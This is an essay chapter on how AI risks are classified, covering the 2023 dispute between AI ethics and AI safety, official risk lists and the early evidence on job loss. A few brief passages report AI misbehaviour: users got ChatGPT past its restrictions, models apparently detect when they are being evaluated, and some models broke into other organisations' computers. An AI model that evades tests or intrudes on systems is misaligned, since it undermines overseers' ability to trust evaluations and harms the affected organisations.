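Misuse was the most obvious omission. Russell and colleagues had thought people would probably use AI in cyberattacks, but they treated this as one part of computer security. In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors made misuse a subject of its own in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible. For example, a personal message is more likely than a standard one to trick someone into revealing a password, but researching each victim takes time. Software that did the research and writing could send personal messages to thousands of people. The report also covered drone attacks and fake videos in politics. Brundage and his co-authors recommended that researchers consider possible misuse before publishing, and a year later OpenAI cited concerns about misuse when it delayed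 the full release of its language model GPT-2.

In 2015, Open Philanthropy described the risks of advanced AI as "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents", a common way of dividing them. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who studied AI policy at Oxford, objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that both categories direct attention to the last person or machine in a chain of events. They added a third category, "structural" risks, in which AI changes people's situations and the choices that make sense to them. For example, if AI made it easier to find an enemy's hidden nuclear missiles, a country that feared losing its own might be tempted to fire them early in a crisis. That could start a war even if every system worked as intended and nobody had set out to misuse AI.

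Job loss fits this description better than it fits either of the older categories. A translation agency that replaces its translators with software has not had an accident or misused the software, and it may have little choice if its competitors have already done the same.

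## The quarrel over extinction warnings, 2020 to 2023, and a later test of it

Researchers who wanted to stop dividing AI risks into near-term and long-term had little success. By the spring of 2023, people in AI ethics and AI safety were attacking each other's priorities in open letters and the press. The main charge was that warnings about extinction distract from harm that AI already does. Some of the bitterness dated from a dispute at Google that was not about extinction.

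### Gebru leaves Google

On December 2, 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written *Gender Shades*, announced that the company had forced her out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that she had offered to resign and that Google had accepted. According to Fortune (2020), both sides agreed that she left after Google asked her to withdraw a paper about large language models. Google was already using one such model in its search engine.

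According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), Dean wrote that Gebru's paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Google had been given only a day to review it. But the draft cited 128 works, and another Google researcher said the company had never checked his own papers for anything but sensitive material. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter.

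The published version, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, covers four problems with ever larger language models:

- Training them uses a lot of energy. One training procedure emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year.
- They learn from internet text, which overrepresents young people and rich countries and contains racist and sexist language. Nobody can check a collection that large.
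- The race for size takes effort away from other kinds of research.
- Readers assume that fluent text has meaning behind it, although the models only predict which words are likely to appear together.

Bender and her co-authors wanted developers to weigh the costs before building a model and to collect only as much data as they could document. A safety researcher could have agreed with much of this. But *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how people in AI ethics came to feel that companies had punished their colleagues for pointing out present harms and then welcomed warnings about future ones.

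### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than 100 million people were using it by January, according to Murray (2023). News coverage became more fearful. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports a study in which two people sorted 400 news sentences that involved danger, half from before the launch and half from after. The share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Much of the increase came from specific dangers such as fraud, but vague threats also roughly doubled.

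In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), including Elon Musk and the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with "propaganda and untruth", "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, or risk losing control of civilization.

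The letter raised misinformation first, then job loss and misalignment. It did not mention discrimination, although the first work cited in its notes was the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), four of that paper's authors, replied on March 31 in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They supported the letter's proposal to label AI-generated media but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed it. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it makes the software seem responsible for decisions that companies make.

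Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Reuters also noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published the same day, called discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and effects on labor "deeply concerning" and said that work on present and future harms was "not mutually exclusive". Gebru and her co-authors had overstated their case, since the letter's first question was about propaganda and its proposals included audits and legal liability. But they were right that the letter left out discrimination, which the institute added only in a document that the signers had not endorsed.

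The next warning was a one-sentence statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. On May 30, 2023, more than 350 people signed the statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023).

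The statement left out jobs, fairness and propaganda, and did not explain how AI might cause extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main routes: people might use AI to make something like an engineered virus, or AI might escape control and pursue its own goals. Because the statement named neither route, people who feared terrorists and people who feared misalignment could both sign it. In Entman's terms, it defined a problem and judged it serious but offered no cause or remedy, so the chief executives who signed it did not have to promise anything.

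Critics soon responded. The editors of *Nature* wrote in an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). A week later, an article in *The Washington Post* called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk".

That November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, but they concentrated on the most capable AI models and the possibility of catastrophic harm. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticized focusing on doomsday scenarios at the expense of more immediate risks. Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit's emphasis by comparing it with climate summits, which give global warming priority over air pollution because warming is a global problem. The comparison is only partly convincing,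 since companies also sell biased software across borders.

### The distraction argument

The complaint was older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford had made it in 2016, and an expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* warned that stories about superintelligence are easy to tell, which doesn't mean that the greatest risk lies there. In 2023 the argument usually had three premises:

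1. Attention, money and political time for AI risks are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of them away from harms that AI already causes.
3. The same talk serves AI companies, because it makes their products seem powerful and helps them shape regulation.

The argument's supporters conclude that people should talk less about extinction. The third premise explains why the problem would last, since companies have the money to keep a convenient subject on the agenda.

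The best version of the argument is about institutions, and it applies even if everyone involved is sincere. Suppose a government has time to pass only one AI law this year. An AI company suggests requiring licenses for models more powerful than any on sale, and respected scientists who fear extinction agree. If the government passes that law, ministers can say they have acted and the company looks responsible, but a woman wrongly rejected by a hiring program has no more rights than before.

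According to Bristow and colleagues, extinction talk can benefit companies by publicizing the power of their products, attracting investment, and letting them ask for regulation without accepting rules for their existing products. They add that well-meaning academics can unintentionally promote corporate interests. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained in Scientific American that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or academic groups heavily funded by industry, so companies also influence the evidence that policymakers rely on.

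Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further and criticized the movement's intellectual roots. They coined the term TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, and longtermists emphasize the interests of the many people who might live in the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarizes the argument. Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of human-level AI to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that racist, sexist and other discriminatory attitudes survive among the people pursuing such AI. In their view, these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

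If Gebru and Torres are right, many of the people who warn about AI want much the same future as the people who build it. They would then be poor judges of which harms deserve attention, especially harms to people unlike themselves.

Some of this history is well documented, including the Extropians' early discussions of misalignment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who considers himself closer to AI safety, accepts that the leading companies endorse safety while racing to build more powerful systems (Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*). But he accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton misleadingly. Hinton had called smarter-than-human AI a more serious threat than discrimination, but according to Häggström, they cut the end of the sentence, where Hinton said that discrimination was happening now and needed urgent attention.

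The larger problem is that an idea's origins do not show whether it is true. Wiener's argument about the bottle factory, for example, does not depend on anyone's view of future generations. The history is better evidence of what a group may overlook than of how dangerous AI is.

### How the premises hold up

Häggström disputes the assumption that the total amount of attention is fixed. Interest in AI safety could make people take all AI risks more seriously, and some of the extra attention could go to AI ethics.

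Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles a year about AI risk, 80 on present harms and 20 on extinction. If the total stays at 100 and extinction coverage grows to 50 articles, only 50 are left for present harms. But if public interest raises the total to 160, the same 50 articles on extinction leave 110 for present harms. The share of coverage about present harms has then dropped from 80% to 69%, even though the newspaper publishes 30 more articles about them. Two people could disagree about whether extinction warnings had distracted from present harms because one measured the share of coverage and the other counted articles.

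The first premise is more plausible for governments than for the public, because a summit lasts two days and a parliament has a limited timetable, while a newspaper can publish more articles.

The evidence on the second premise is mixed but mostly against the argument. Häggström cites a review of 2023 that found a clear increase in attention and resources for AI ethics after the two spring letters. He warns that other events that year could explain the increase, and ChatGPT is an obvious candidate. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

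These examples show that politicians continued to act on present harms, but not how much more they would have done without the warnings. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which would do little to prevent extinction.

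Swoboda and colleagues answer the third premise by arguing that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. The comparison with tobacco is weak, because making a cigarette deadlier doesn't make it a better product, while an AI system powerful enough to be dangerous may also be powerful enough to make money. Their better evidence is that companies disagreed with each other. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wanted attention on current problems and was skeptical of futuristic predictions, much as Gomez was. If extinction talk were simply good for business, we would expect more of the industry to have welcomed it.

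Companies could also benefit from a warning that happens to be true. Häggström considers the reality of the risk the central issue, and the main weakness of the distraction argument is that it leaves this issue open. Money spent on preventing extinction by AI is wasted if the threat is what the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker called a "ghost story", whether or not the spending distracts anyone. But a substantial risk deserves some attention even if other problems then get less. The argument identifies a possible harm of talking about extinction, but nobody can decide whether that harm is worth accepting without first estimating the risk.

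### What happened when people read the headlines

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, tested the second premise directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. They preregistered the experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

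They randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

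Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses, so without the adjustment, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance alone.

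| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
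| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, the figures for those harms should be negative, but only one of the seven is.

In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, about 5% of the scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study, which was larger and partly meant to check the earlier ones, found a small change in the opposite direction. Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a more accurate summary than their title. A large effect on readers looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

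Participants in every group considered present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses more likely than existential risks, which is unsurprising because some of these harms had already happened. Participants expected both kinds of risk to have about the same impact if they occurred.

The experiments measured what individuals thought right after reading five headlines. A participant can rate both extinction and biased hiring nine out of ten, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the findings count against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to official agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It contrasts the findings with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas push documented harms out of view. Testing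 that argument would require records of grants and laws instead of survey answers. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes worded the conclusion carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Could the two sides work together?

In the version of his essay published in 2026, Häggström argues that the conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings. For example, critics often assumed that AI safety was about people in the distant future, but by 2024 many safety researchers expected dangerous systems within ten years. Häggström used to defend AI safety by appealing to future generations. He now thinks this gives the impression that the matter can wait, and that it is simpler to say AI could kill people alive today.

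He also thinks both groups have the same technical problem. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to produce racist slurs and explain how to cook methamphetamine, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Häggström quotes, concluded that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it should be on the same side, because companies "do not know how to control their AIs". A method that made models reliably follow such restrictions would help both groups.

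Häggström sees a common opponent in the accelerationists, who fear that caution and regulation will delay the benefits of AI. But in a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential risk, the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell sided with the accelerationist Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark.

Häggström expected to find both sides telling each other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from people in AI ethics. He may have noticed his opponents' insults more readily than his own side's. Bristow and colleagues record complaints in both directions, including that safety advocates dismissed work on bias as "pet issues".

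Bristow and colleagues identify two disagreements that would remain even if both sides cleared up their misunderstandings. People in AI safety think uncontrollable AI is a serious possibility, while people in AI ethics generally consider it negligible for the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to focus on protecting as many people as possible, including future generations, whereas ethics researchers give priority to those who are already worst off.

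People who disagree about AI risks can still support the same rules. The institute's pause letter and the reply to it both called for labels on synthetic media and for companies to be held responsible for harm. In October 2023 the institute joined Encode Justice, a youth organization, in a letter proposing three American policies to deal with both current and future harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two communities cooperate in this way, working on shared problems such as transparency and weak governance while being open about what they still dispute. They prefer this to attacking the other side, ignoring it, or sharing conferences without discussing the disagreement. Such cooperation did not end the quarrel, which returned in the politics of autumn 2026.

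## Official lists of risks and the rise of misuse, 2023 to 2026

While researchers argued about which AI risks deserved attention, governments and companies had to choose some for their laws, reports and safety tests. Most included misuse, especially the use of AI to help with weapons and cyberattacks. They usually included misalignment too, under the name "loss of control". Job loss and fairness appeared less consistently, and since early 2025 several governments have dropped or delayed rules on fairness.

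### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements apply in stages, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The Act mostly sorts AI systems by their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior and treating them worse as a result. It allows "high-risk" uses if developers and users meet certain requirements. These uses include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

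These requirements are meant partly to protect "fundamental rights", which include equal treatment. The developer of a hiring tool, for example, has to check its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Fairness therefore has a firmer place in the Act than misalignment or job loss.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm. Examples in the Act's preamble include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful bias. The law therefore covers both misuse and misalignment, but mainly for a small number of models.

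The EU AI Act does not include job loss among the risks it covers. It classes hiring software as high-risk because the software could treat applicants unfairly, but nothing in the Act stops an employer from replacing all its recruiters with a tool that meets the requirements.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers for the second edition, which does not list the United States among them. That edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories.

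| Category | Sections |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on the labor market; risks to human autonomy |

Half of the eight sections are about misuse. Misalignment comes under loss of control, and job loss has its own section, but fairness has none. The 2025 edition did cover bias, along with privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Bengio and colleagues then narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems. They left broader social effects to others, including a United Nations scientific panel on AI. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

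The report concentrates on subjects where scientists are still very uncertain, so it can drop a risk partly because researchers understand it fairly well. The omission of bias therefore doesn't mean that the evidence for it is weak. But this focus on uncertainty can't fully explain the omission, because the report still covers some harms that it considers well documented, such as those from AI-generated media.

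The report's evidence predates December 2025, and AI has advanced a lot since then. By December 2025, criminals and state-linked hackers were already using AI, and in one competition an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The evidence on jobs was weaker. Researchers had found no effect on total employment, although demand for early-career workers seemed to be falling in some occupations, such as writing. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough to escape human control.

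The report also uses "systemic risk" differently from the EU, to mean a risk that comes from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. If a chatbot helped a terrorist make a virus, that would be a systemic risk under the AI Act but malicious use in the report. The report counts mass unemployment as a systemic risk, while the Act has no rules to prevent it. Counts of how often official documents mention "systemic risk" therefore combine different kinds of risk.

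### What companies test for

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework, a document that explains how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Many of these frameworks rely on "if-then" commitments. The company chooses a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with little training make a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests new models against that threshold. The company promises to add safeguards if a model reaches the threshold or if the tests cannot rule this out.

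Most companies test for similar capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that could improve itself, which might make it harder to control. Chinese organizations have adopted the format too. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released version 2.0 of their framework in July 2026.

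Fairness and job loss are normally absent from the frameworks, probably because they don't suit the if-then format, which works best for dangers that grow with a model's abilities and that a company can detect before release. A hiring model can be biased without being very capable, and the harm depends partly on how an employer uses it. Companies may also test for bias separately, so its absence from a framework does not show that they ignore it. Job loss does grow with a model's abilities, but few companies would hold back a product because it could replace workers.

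*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about power concentration, arguing that no company will write binding rules about its own share of the market. It scored policies by how well they dealt with each type of risk. Only 2% of the scores were for provisions backed by enforcement, and nearly all of those were in the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms.

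Even for the risks they cover, the frameworks depend on tests that are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so a company could miss a dangerous capability.

| | Job loss | Fairness | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Missing | Central to the high-risk rules | Part of systemic risk | Part of systemic risk |
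| International AI Safety Report 2026 | One section | Missing | One section, on loss of control | Four sections |
| Company frameworks | Missing | Missing | Loss of control | Weapons and cyberattacks |

Only misalignment and misuse appear in all three rows.

### What 74 lists of risks contain

The review behind MIT's AI Risk Repository covers many more lists. In the March 2026 edition, Slattery and colleagues examined 74 documents that classify AI risks, including 43 from a search that began with 17,288 records and 31 that experts recommended. Only 15 are reports by governments, companies or other organizations. The rest are academic papers, so the review mostly measures which risks researchers list.

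| Domain | Share of documents that cover it | Most common risk in the domain |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | Lack of capability or robustness (56%) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | Inequality and employment quality (44%) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%) |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%) |
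| Privacy and security | 67% | Loss of privacy (56%) |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | Loss of human agency and autonomy (34%) |
| Misinformation | 47% | False or misleading information (37%) |

The figures for individual risks are more useful here than the domain figures, because a document that mentions only unreliable software counts toward the 78% for AI system safety. Unfair discrimination is the most common of the 24 risks, at 63%. AI pursuing its own goals is sixth, at 49%, and inequality and employment quality is seventh, at 44%. Power concentration is at 41%.

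The strict claim, that the three concerns take the top three places, is therefore false on this measure. The loose claim is also false, because the four entries that correspond to these concerns account for about 18% of the risks in the database. They would account for 17% if all 24 entries were equally common.

The average document covers 8 of the 24 risks, with a range from 1 to 20. A 2023 paper led by Google DeepMind, which proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities, covers just two. Only 14 documents include all three concerns (discrimination, employment and AI pursuing its own goals), based on Slattery and colleagues' table of what each document covers.

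Five of those 14 are official or were commissioned by governments: two British papers from 2023, a 2024 framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee, and the 2024 and 2025 versions of the International AI Safety Report. So some official lists did include all three concerns for a while, though always with others. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report leaves out discrimination, and the American government's 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI covers discrimination but not misalignment or job loss.

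The way Slattery and colleagues chose documents affects these numbers. They excluded documents in languages other than English and those about only one kind of risk, such as a detailed study of discrimination. They also counted related papers separately. Three of the 74 documents come from overlapping teams led by Laura Weidinger at Google DeepMind, and all three list employment. In a sample this small, a few related papers could change the order of risks that are only a few percentage points apart.

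### What 1,000 governance documents cover

Passing a law or regulation takes more political effort than publishing a list of risks, so researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have also mapped which risks governments write about. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes the latest version of this map, from April 2026, which covers more than 1,000 documents.

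The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts about AI. A language model scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of the 24 risks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) counts coverage as good only if the document refers to the risk clearly and specifically and describes it in several sentences. CSET reports that the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents.

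The most widely covered risks in the documents include security vulnerabilities, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The least widely covered are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, power concentration and environmental harm. Misalignment, job loss and unfairness are in neither group. The devaluation of human effort is related to job loss, but it mainly concerns creative work, as when a model copies an illustrator's style.

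Governance failure also came near the top, but an earlier page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model had misapplied the category and that nobody should rely on the result. More generally, the model tended to score documents too highly when they used governance language. The researchers are still checking its accuracy and describe the scores as a guide to broad patterns.

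Most of the documents are American. Many are proposals, so a bill that never passed can count as much as a law. AGORA also leaves out general laws that don't mention AI, such as the one behind the age claims against Workday, so the map probably understates how much the law protects people from unfair treatment.

The earlier page suggested that legislators were more willing to support the safety of AI models than to deal with risks centered on people. The current version says the pattern may instead reflect which subjects already had technical or legal frameworks. That explanation seems more likely, because governments had privacy laws and security standards long before ChatGPT but nothing comparable for limiting the power of AI companies.

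### Fairness loses ground

When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter published by UK Parliament (2025), he wrote that it would study risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

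Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected what the team had always prioritized, and that his department dealt with bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British AI and society research group, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle may have been right about the team's daily work, but the government had still narrowed the institute's remit by removing a subject Sunak had named. The institute has kept the new name.

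In January 2025, US President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had covered bias. That July, the administration's *AI Action Plan* recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guide to managing AI risks. An executive order issued the same day required federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models. Bias remained a federal concern, but officials now mostly used the word to mean political slant rather than worse treatment of women or minorities.

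The administration also tried to override state AI laws. One target was Colorado's, which was billed as the country's first "comprehensive AI law" when it passed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law covered AI that helps make important decisions, for instance about jobs, housing or health care. Companies would have had to assess these systems' effects and take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination".

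That law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. On April 27 a federal court temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis, who had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, signed a replacement on May 14, about six weeks before the original was due to take effect.

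The new law applies from January 1, 2027. It drops the required impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026), along with any mention of algorithmic discrimination (CFO Dive). It mainly requires companies to tell people about their use of automated decisions. The old law would have required a company with a biased hiring tool to try to fix it. Under the new law, a rejected applicant may learn that software was involved, but she would have to rely on older civil-rights laws to challenge the result.

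The EU delayed its rules on fairness but did not drop them. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the start of the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The requirements for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. The website *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and banned two more practices.

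The amendment also gives companies a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This makes some work on fairness easier. European privacy law restricts the use of data on people's ethnicity, but nobody can check for unequal treatment of ethnic groups without it, as the inquiry into St George's medical school recognized.

But the amendment did not delay the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, which gained its full enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, as ComplexDiscovery had reported it would. The EU can now act against a developer that neglects the risk of its model helping with a cyberattack, while companies that sell hiring software have until December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

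## Job losses and extinction warnings enter politics, 2025 to 2026

Official lists of AI risks mostly left out job loss, but from 2025 economists could look for it in payroll records instead of predicting which jobs AI might take. They found fewer openings for young office workers and no sign of mass unemployment. Extinction became a political subject more suddenly, in September 2026, after AI companies admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' computers.

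### Young workers in exposed occupations

Three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, wrote the best-known payroll study. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They kept only firms that used ADP throughout the period, so that a firm joining or leaving ADP would not look like hiring or firing. For each age group in an occupation, they set employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, at 100. A later reading of 90 means the group has shrunk by a tenth.

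A study from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found that in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as customer service, employment of young workers fell while employment of older workers held steady or kept growing. The first version, from August 2025, found a 13% fall for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The economists compared these workers to canaries in a coal mine.

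Comparing age groups within an occupation helps rule out a general drop in demand, for customer service for example, because that should affect workers of all ages. But the cause could still be something other than AI. Employers who expect a bad year often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts beginners most.

Researchers who looked at the whole labor market found much less disruption. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the Budget Lab at Yale tracked the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Large-scale automation by AI should have reduced the share of people working in the most exposed occupations, but the Budget Lab found broad stability.

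Both findings can be right. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, and their number falls by 13% while the number of older workers stays the same. The occupation shrinks by about 1%, which is easy to miss in national figures, even though the 13% fall is serious for new graduates.

Some occupations exposed to AI did shrink. According to government figures quoted by the Daily Herald, the number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025. Over three years, the number of credit authorizers, checkers and clerks fell by 26.2% and the number of broadcast announcers and disc jockeys by 20.8%. These figures do not show what caused the declines, and radio stations had been cutting announcers long before ChatGPT.

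In May 2026, Erika McEntarfer, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until President Trump fired her, said AI's effect on the labor market was "likely small right now", according to *A reality check on the AI jobs hysteria* (2026).

### The missing white-collar jobs

Guy Berger, director of economic research at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, was similarly cautious in December 2025. He said there was some evidence that AI was reducing entry-level work, but it was "unclear how much it matters in aggregate" (S&P Global, 2025). Eleven months later, his institute published an estimate with RAISE US, a nonprofit co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo.

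*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes how researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment to 2026. On that trend there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there were only about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place".

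The 1.5 million figure is the gap between actual white-collar employment and the level predicted by a trend, so it depends heavily on the trend. If annual growth after 2019 would have been 0.3 percentage points lower even without AI, the predicted level would now be about 700,000 jobs lower and nearly half the gap would disappear. Slower growth is plausible because the American population has been growing more slowly. The actual fall in white-collar employment since April 2023 does not depend on the trend and is harder to explain away, especially as other kinds of employment grew.

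The researchers also looked at job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it had hardly changed. If the average share were 20%, that would mean a fall to between 18.4% and 19.4%. The decline is modest, but it is where one would expect AI to have an effect. The researchers worry that beginners will lose the routine work that used to give them experience.

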